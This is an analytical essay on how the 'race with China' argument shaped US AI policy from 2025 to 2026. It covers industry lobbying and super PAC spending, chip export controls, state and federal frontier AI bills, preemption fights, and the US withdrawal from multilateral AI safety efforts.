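This is the best available evidence that lobbying changed a decision on AI. Trump reversed himself within hours of the calls, which his own staff had not expected. But the accounts rely heavily on unnamed officials, and Trump may have disliked the draft anyway. The order still came out twelve days later, with a shorter review. The callers did not speak for the whole industry, since technology companies had broadly supported testing, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

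Raschka measured a lead of about 90 days between the best public models. But a review before release would not have stopped a company from using its new model internally to build the next one, so it would have shortened the lead by much less than a 90-day pause in development would have.

### The money

Leading the Future, the largest political network that favours fast AI development, began in August 2025. It is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Fortune (2025) reported at its launch that it had $100 million in backing and would support friendly candidates in both parties and align with Sacks's position on regulation. The group promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

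Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave the group $25 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reported that the group said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026.

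Meta put $65 million into four super PACs of its own, which focused on the states, particularly those considering AI bills or bans on new data centres. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) cites a New York Times report that two of them returned $25 million to the company in July and August. Meta called the refunds "adjustments". Brockman reportedly cancelled plans to give Leading the Future a further $25 million.

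Meta also funds the American Edge Project, a nonprofit advocacy group that ran television and Facebook ads in 2025 about the AI race with China. The group's funding is harder to trace because, as NOTUS points out, nonprofits don't have to name their donors. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, has argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead". After Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation at a 2026 event with two Chinese scientists, Kelly said that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

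The main network opposing the accelerationists is Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. According to WYSU (2026), a public radio station, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit in February 2026, and Public First's committees had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by late June. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic did not allow its money to be spent on elections, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself. Accelerationists started earlier and raised more, but their opponents outspent them in the race where both sides spent the most.

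### What the money bought

That race was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies that he would not be taking his cues "from either of you", Fortune (2026) reported.

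The table adds some of the closer November races, using figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that supports data centres | Graham lost |
| Montana's 1st district | $590,000 from Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
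| North Carolina's 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | Buckhout was nominated, then lost |
| Florida's 25th district | $260,000 from Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D); $857,000 from Public First for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado's 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama's 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques was nominated, then lost |

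Neither network did well in these races, but the results are weak evidence of whether voters agreed with either. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans in close races would probably have lost whoever paid for their advertising. There is more direct evidence that AI money had become a liability in South Carolina, where the winner, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

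Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Spending in safe seats inflates a group's win rate, as *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

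Leading the Future copied Fairshake's methods. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead the AI group, had advised Fairshake, which spent heavily in 2024 to unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. Such spending is meant to frighten the politicians who remain. If it works, lawmakers quietly drop bills they would otherwise have introduced, and those bills don't appear in the record of wins and losses.

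There is little sign that AI money has had that effect. Brad Carson, who leads Public First's nonprofit, told CNBC that he was seeing more AI bills in Congress. Carson has an interest in saying so, but Leicht, who wants the accelerationists to succeed, also thought in April that the attacks on Bores had raised his profile and brought him donations. Even Fairshake now looks less frightening. The crypto industry spent $64 million, most of it through Fairshake, trying to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won anyway. In October Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

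### The quarrel over selling chips

People who want light regulation at home disagree about exporting chips to China. David Feith, who worked on technology at the National Security Council until April 2025, gave the hawks' case to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, argues that computing power is China's main weakness, and that American companies would ease it by selling China chips. He cites estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as those of Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

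Sacks and Nvidia say that America wins when the rest of the world depends on its technology. They argue that Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips will buy Huawei's, and that the money will help Huawei catch up.

Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to provoke it, so it would pursue self-reliance in chips whatever the United States did. He also expects Chinese companies to use American chips to build cloud services that compete with American ones in other countries. He sees no conflict between strict export controls and light regulation at home, arguing that the United States would never have sold rockets to the Soviet Union in the name of free enterprise.

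The administration has changed its position on chip exports to China several times. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and in July it allowed sales again. In December it approved sales of the more powerful H200 but continued to bar Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The Commerce Department set fairly strict licensing rules for the H200, and by April 2026 none had reached China. Feith suggests that Beijing may have wanted its companies to use Huawei chips, or that some buyers were already getting better chips through smugglers and overseas data centres.

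On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that companies needed a licence to sell advanced chips, including Blackwells, to Chinese firms in third countries such as Malaysia. Feith thinks that Chinese subsidiaries had been buying them there legally for months. The older restrictions on those subsidiaries were part of a Biden-era rule that the administration had stopped enforcing in May 2025 without formally replacing it. Under the new guidance, Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips through the cloud.

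Sacks can distrust China's promises and want to sell it chips without contradicting himself. Selling chips doesn't depend on China restraining itself, as a treaty does, because the seller gets paid either way. The United States can also withhold its best chips and stop selling the others if relations worsen. On this view, a China that relies on American hardware is easier to control than one that makes its own.

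The answer is less convincing when a sale comes with conditions, because a licence that bars military use depends on the buyer truthfully reporting who will use the chips. US officials have few ways to check, and although they can stop future sales, they cannot take back chips that are already in China. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Reuters reported that Super Micro's buyers included two universities close to the Chinese military.

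Sacks's warning about the American lead is harder to reconcile with chip sales, which would shorten that lead far more than safety testing would, according to the estimate in Astral Codex Ten. Supporters of the sales therefore have to believe that making China dependent on American chips is worth losing months of the lead. Beijing's apparent reluctance to buy H200s suggests that it also sees the danger of dependence and may not let its companies fall into it.

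The sellers' argument also creates a problem for opponents of a treaty. If China's need for American chips gives Washington power over Beijing, Washington could enforce an agreement by cutting off supplies if China broke it. Under the hawks' policy, China has less to lose from a cutoff, although the United States could still offer to relax the controls in return for inspections.

### Lobbying, agreement and belief

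Lobbying may also have influenced the July 2025 decision to allow H20 sales, which came days after Huang met Trump at the White House. But American officials were then negotiating with China over rare earths, and they described the chip sales as part of those talks. The timing fits both Nvidia's lobbying and the trade negotiations, so the evidence that lobbying influenced the decision is weaker than it is for the May 2026 order.

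Most of the administration's main decisions on AI came before the big political spending. Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, Vance attacked excessive regulation in Paris the next month, and the White House published its AI Action Plan in July. Leading the Future did not start until August, so its money can't explain any of these actions. Technology companies had given to Trump's inauguration fund earlier, but the $1 million gifts from Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and others were a small part of the $239 million it raised, and they bought goodwill on many subjects besides AI.

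The White House did not welcome Leading the Future. Vlasto had once worked for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and the group planned to support candidates from both parties. A person familiar with Trump's thinking told NBC News that this was "a slap in the face", according to *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. The complaint suggests that the administration was not following the group's instructions.

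Accelerationists had the most influence with a president who already agreed with them and could act without Congress. They had achieved less in Congress, where campaign money should matter most. Leicht judged in April 2026 that they had only managed a draw with their opponents, although Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers. Congress had passed neither substantial AI regulation nor a ban on state AI laws.

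Sincere belief may explain as much of the arguments' influence as financial interest does. Transformer, which is critical of the race argument, accepts that some people who make it are true believers with legitimate concerns. Senior Biden officials also thought the United States was in a race with China, and responded with export controls that cost American chip companies sales. Some research organisations that shaped their views received money from a foundation that was worried about catastrophic risks from AI and had no obvious reason to want weaker rules.

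Some people also appear to have invoked China as a sales tactic. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman sought billions of dollars in federal money for OpenAI by warning intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Samm Sacks, the researcher who had attended the Shanghai conference, described the incentive in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

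Belief and interest are hard to separate for most of the officials in the table, because someone who expects AI to transform the economy will tend both to invest in it and to oppose rules that might slow it down. The two are easier to tell apart when they conflict. Nvidia's position on exports follows its interest closely, since a company concerned above all with keeping China behind would not ask to sell it chips. Sacks's call in May fits belief somewhat better, because he objected to a testing scheme that much of the industry was prepared to accept.

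## How the China argument was used against domestic AI laws

Accelerationists have had far more American laws than treaties to oppose. State lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a trade group's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Few of them concerned frontier models. The disputes over those few, and over federal attempts to override state law, show how persuasive the China argument is when set against concerns about children, jobs and states' rights.

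### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California came close to enacting the first American law requiring companies to test powerful AI models before releasing them. SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, noted that without a federal law, the bill would have become the national standard in practice.

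Developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They would have needed a way to switch their models off. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), both duties applied only to models that a developer directly controlled. A company therefore would not have had to shut down copies of an open-weight model run by other people.

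Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that asked Californians to contact their assembly members. Transformer reported that the site warned SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Wiener replied that the bill asked large companies to test their models for catastrophic risks, as they had already promised to do. If the companies were keeping that promise, the tests would have taken little extra time. But the liability was new and might reasonably have made a company more cautious.

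Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September without mentioning China. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. But he accepted that there was a problem to solve, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

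Newsom began by pointing out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, used the same figure in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to argue that his veto was a setback for responsible AI around the world.

The campaign got the veto it wanted, but there is little evidence that the China argument was the reason. Newsom did not cite fear of falling behind China in his veto message, though it would have been a respectable reason and he had no obvious motive for hiding it. He could have left out his real motives, and the industry had lobbied him hard. The reasons he gave don't fully explain the veto, because the law he signed a year later also covers only the largest models.

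### Biden's order and the AI Action Plan

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required less of developers than SB 1047. Companies training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations had to tell the federal government about the training, their security measures and the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission to release a model.

Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, as the Republican platform had promised the summer before. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, so David Sacks was justifying the decision after the fact when he said R1 showed Trump was right to cancel the order. R1 was also an odd example, because training it took about a twenty-fifth of the computation that triggered the order's reporting requirement. An American company could have built the same model without reporting it.

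Three days later Trump signed a replacement order. Abiri cites the administration's claim that AI safeguards threatened "American technological leadership" as an example of what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the view that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Trump did not have to defend that view in Congress, because a president can cancel a predecessor's order without congressional approval.

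The White House then asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and brought it into every proposal, according to Transformer. It gave beating China as the reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright limits on training data. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The link to China is stronger for data centres than for copyright, because computing power is the main American advantage, while a company that wants free training data would want it even without a rival abroad.

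The White House's July 2025 plan was milder towards the states than many companies had hoped. It recommended that agencies avoid giving AI funding to states with burdensome AI rules, but added that Washington should not interfere with prudent state laws. It also kept the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, and called for it to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Although the plan opens by declaring a race for dominance, the administration saw some testing as useful for winning it.

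### The ten-year ban on state laws

By then the most ambitious attempt to stop state AI regulation had failed. House Republicans had put a ten-year ban into the budget bill that carried much of Trump's domestic programme. With some exceptions, the ban would have stopped states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The House passed the bill by one vote on 22 May 2025.

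Abiri writes that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI race to China without the ban. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate commerce committee, had held a hearing that month called "Winning the AI Race". Supporters reasoned that fifty sets of rules would slow American developers down, while their Chinese competitors answered to one government. This makes some sense for state laws on frontier models. But the ban would also have stopped states from enforcing laws on deepfakes, children's chatbots and the software that insurers use to assess customers, and blocking those laws would not have helped anyone train a better model.

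The resistance that mattered most came from Republicans:

- Marsha Blackburn, a senator from Tennessee, wanted Congress to protect children online before it stopped states from doing so. Her state had also passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices.
- Marjorie Taylor Greene, a congresswoman from Georgia, had voted for the budget bill. She then said that she had not known about the ban, and called it a violation of states' rights.
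- Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and once Trump's press secretary, led 17 Republican governors in asking Congress to remove it.
- Josh Hawley, who has proposed federal evaluations of advanced models, also opposed it.

Cruz and Blackburn briefly agreed on a five-year version of the ban that would have exempted some laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, if those laws did not unduly burden AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, doubting that the exemptions would hold. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

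That margin exaggerates the opposition, because the ban was going to fail once Blackburn withdrew her support, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. But the budget bill needed only a simple majority and Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so they could have kept the ban without any Democratic votes. The four opponents could reject the ban without denying that China was a threat, because they thought other things mattered more or did not believe that protecting children would help China.

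### Preemption by executive order

House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump acted without Congress and issued Executive Order 14365. In it he argued that the United States was in a race with its adversaries, and that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation. He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving the federal broadband money left over after they have paid for building networks.

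Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers his objections through the year. Butler is right about the basic law. A president can sue a state or attach conditions to some federal money, but normally only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress has given it, can override a valid state law.

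Trump's order also asked officials to draft a national law for Congress, but told them not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, among other subjects. The legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026 sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflicted. EPIC answered that the commission had no power to do this.

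Results in the states have been mixed. In Colorado, Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 law on the use of AI in important decisions. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker law based on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and legislators had already delayed it once, so they might well have weakened it anyway.

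In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. The White House called the bill unfixable, and he withdrew it in early 2026. He plans to bring it back in the coming session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the group that counted the state bills, had asked him to veto it. By June, six months after Trump had warned states against regulating AI, they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

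### The state laws that passed

Newsom signed SB 53, California's second attempt at a frontier AI law, in September 2025. Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, wrote the new bill without the earlier one's liability provisions or its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. He kept mainly the transparency rules, including reports of serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Eight months before Newsom signed it, R1 had made Chinese competition look closer than it had when he vetoed SB 1047. If fear of China had been behind that veto, he should have been more reluctant to sign SB 53.

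Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, days after Trump's order on state laws. She had negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. The research institute LawAI groups the two as laws that require transparency and incident reports from frontier companies. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill in spring 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

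The China argument did not stop these laws, but it may have influenced what they contain. The public record shows only that legislators removed the parts that companies disliked most. Those parts were also the most likely to slow developers down, so someone worried about China would have asked for much the same cuts as someone worried about lawsuits.

As of early December 2026, California's law is in force and New York's is due to take effect in January. By the end of November, no court had ruled against a state AI law as a result of the Justice Department's task force or the Federal Trade Commission's theory, and Congress had not passed any form of preemption.

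### From preemption to a federal floor

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have given CAISI $100 million a year, set up independent audits of frontier companies, and overridden state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the override could reach three state laws on frontier developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group told Congress the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

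Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with the narrower FRONTIER Act. It would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Developers that had also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue of $50 million would have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill. The bill's text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

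This version would have blocked new state duties for developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could have kept their protections for minors and their rules for businesses that use AI. Obernolte said the bill would ensure that "the United States remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He was now citing American leadership to support a federal law that included audits, although accelerationists had cited the same goal to oppose much weaker rules.

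Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing a bill to require a "kill switch". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found senators who expected none of the legislation to advance.

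That month, Senate negotiators still included preemption in the deal. Their draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of November, after Democrats had won the House, the leading bills no longer included that trade. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let stronger state laws stand, which lawyers call floor preemption. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act call their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

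In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare these two with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September by introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but none of the four bills is law.

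| Proposal | Main power over developers | What decides how much it would slow them |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards | How often the government blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model | How long approval takes |
| SAFE AI Act, draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators work inside companies, and officials can limit how fast capabilities grow | How tight the limits are |
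| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Outlaws superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pauses advanced development | How long the pause lasts |

The objection that a rule would let China catch up gets stronger further down the table. An audit that runs alongside development would delay a company very little. A slow approval would cause a longer delay, though only to a model's release and not to its use inside the company. Hashim and colleagues say the SAFE AI Act would let officials in effect ban fully automated AI research. The United States could lose its lead if Chinese companies were free to automate theirs. The bill's supporters would have to argue that the research is too dangerous for anyone to automate yet, or that China would agree to the same limit.

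Sanders and Casar's ban is the most exposed to the China argument. If American developers stopped work and Chinese developers continued at their present pace, a 93-day American lead would be gone in 93 days. Sanders answers that countries should cooperate. After his spring event with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", Transformer reported. The real difficulty with his bill is that Congress cannot make China pass a ban too.

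Opponents of the other bills have used different arguments. At a Washington conference on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued mainly from the cost of complying with conflicting state laws, some of which require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. He said the aim was one national approach, not "preemption for its own sake". Floor preemption would not achieve that, because states could still add their own rules, but a single strict federal law would. The problem of conflicting state laws is therefore not a reason to regulate lightly.

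Some Republicans have also softened the China argument. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas argued in December that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast.

### Where the argument worked and where it failed

The China argument has been most effective when the decision belonged to one person who already agreed with it. Trump needed no votes to cancel Biden's order, publish the Action Plan, direct the Justice Department to challenge state laws, or call off the signing of the testing order in May 2026. Because these decisions required no votes, the next president could reverse all of them in a day, and Trump himself signed a revised testing order within two weeks of calling off the first signing.

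In legislatures, the China argument has met resistance from people with more immediate concerns, the strongest of which has been protecting children. Supporters of preemption made exceptions for laws that protect minors three times in about a year, in the Cruz–Blackburn compromise, Trump's order on state laws and the July version of the FRONTIER Act. These exceptions did little to undermine their argument, since a rule about what a chatbot may say to a twelve-year-old has almost no bearing on who builds the best model. The ten-year ban might have done better if it had applied only to frontier developers from the start.

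States' rights have mattered mainly because they gave Republicans a reason to oppose the White House without siding with Democrats. Two of the clearest examples are from Utah. Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Fiefia would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. His own bill on safety protocols would be a federal matter under that division, but he argues that states have had to act because Congress has not. He has also criticized blocking state AI laws for even three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

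There is less evidence that worries about jobs have changed an outcome. Musicians' livelihoods were part of Blackburn's case against the ban, and labour groups opposed the Great American AI Act, but other objections were at least as prominent in both disputes. None of the main state or federal measures would have done much to protect jobs from AI.

The China argument failed mostly against measures that were unlikely to threaten the US lead in AI, such as rules on deepfakes and published safety policies, so legislators could reject it at little risk. Limits on how fast AI capabilities may grow would be a harder test of their willingness to do so, and neither chamber of Congress has yet voted on one.

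## How the United States turned away from multilateral AI safety talks

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, no international agreement limited what American companies could build. The Biden administration had left voluntary declarations, summits and joint tests, and neither of the two main arguments against a treaty applied to them. The Trump administration still turned against most of them, so its officials must have had other objections.

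### What Biden's officials had built

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the Bletchley Declaration, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and agreed to study the risks together and keep meeting. While in Britain for the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would create an AI Safety Institute within NIST, the federal standards agency.

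American diplomats then wrote the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote in March 2024 with more than 120 co-sponsors. That November, the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network included nine countries and the European Union, but not China. Before the meeting, some of the institutes had run the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in method changed the scores, so one government can't rely on another's test results unless they share methods.

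Republicans paid less attention to Bletchley than to Biden's executive order, which he had signed two days before the summit. In their 2024 platform, they said the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and they promised AI development rooted in free speech. Senator Ted Cruz targeted the international side more directly, asking the attorney general during the San Francisco meeting to look into foreign influence on American AI policy. He singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, and complained that European governments were promoting heavy-handed regulation in the United States.

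### Vance in Paris

France hosted the third summit in the series in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the name. Vice President JD Vance said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a forceful rejection of European-style regulation.

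The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists Vance's four aims: to keep American AI the world's gold standard, avoid excessive regulation, keep ideological bias out of AI systems, and make sure workers benefit from the technology. Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025), and he wanted power stations and chip factories built instead.

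Most of his examples of bad regulation were European laws already in force. He said small companies faced endless costs under the EU's privacy law, and that some had found it easier to block European users. He attacked the Digital Services Act as a way of policing speech. The act makes large online platforms deal with illegal content and assess risks such as disinformation. He said that governments should ask whether safety rules requested by a big company would benefit the public or the company. He also warned other governments against tightening rules on American technology firms.

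These are reasonable complaints to raise with the European Union, but they had little to do with the statement proposed in Paris, which would not have regulated anyone.

In the same speech, Vance criticised authoritarian governments, plainly with China in mind, though he didn't name it. According to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he said hostile adversaries had used AI to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", and that some had stolen the technology to strengthen their armies and spy agencies. He told the other leaders that partnering with such governments never pays off. His examples were security cameras and 5G equipment, which he said authoritarian states subsidise and export cheaply to get inside a buyer's information networks. He was warning against buying Chinese equipment, and didn't argue that China would sign an AI agreement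 and break it.

More than 60 nations, including China, signed the summit's joint statement, but the Associated Press (2025) noted that the United States did not. The statement called for AI that was inclusive, sustainable and open as well as safe. The administration didn't explain its refusal in detail. It was then removing programmes on diversity and climate from much of the federal government, so it probably objected to the language on inclusion and sustainability at least as much as to the safety content.

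Britain also refused to sign, for nearly the opposite reason. A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, though this is hard to check because Britain also wanted a trade deal with Trump. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, a change consistent with both a concern for national security and a wish to align with Washington.

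### A new job for the safety institute

Reuters reported that the delegation to Paris did not include staff from the American institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" for far too long.

The centre, which had earlier brought foreign testers together in San Francisco, kept much of its old work. Under voluntary agreements with companies, it would still test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to look for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in rival countries' models, and to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

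Practical cooperation on AI safety held up better than the speeches would suggest. The network of institutes continued with the United States as a member, although in December 2025 it also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the summer of 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

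### At the United Nations

The administration did not oppose the UN's main AI initiative when it began. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess AI's risks and benefits, and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments would compare policies. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the European Union's speaker welcomed the text's adoption by consensus. The United States could have demanded a vote on it, as it did at the same meeting on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, where it lost 114 to 1.

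Four weeks later Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected international control of AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that he also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", along with social equity and climate catastrophism. The government repeated its position that autumn in a statement to the UN committee on disarmament, calling efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive". Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reported that the government preferred to work with like-minded countries. Axios (2025) pointed out that this could leave the United States outside any global agreement on how to handle an AI disaster.

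The day before Kratsios spoke, by contrast, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

Trump did not explain how the system would work. The Bush administration had rejected an inspection protocol for the convention in 2001, after years of international negotiations, arguing that inspectors would miss cheaters and expose the secrets of American companies and defence programmes. AI might help by spotting odd patterns in trade records, satellite images or scientific papers, but a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Still, Trump was proposing to address the risk of cheating with better verification, which his officials have not proposed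 for AI itself.

By February 2026 the United States also opposed the scientific panel. When the Secretary-General's 40 nominees came up for approval, the American representative asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, she called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone the technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

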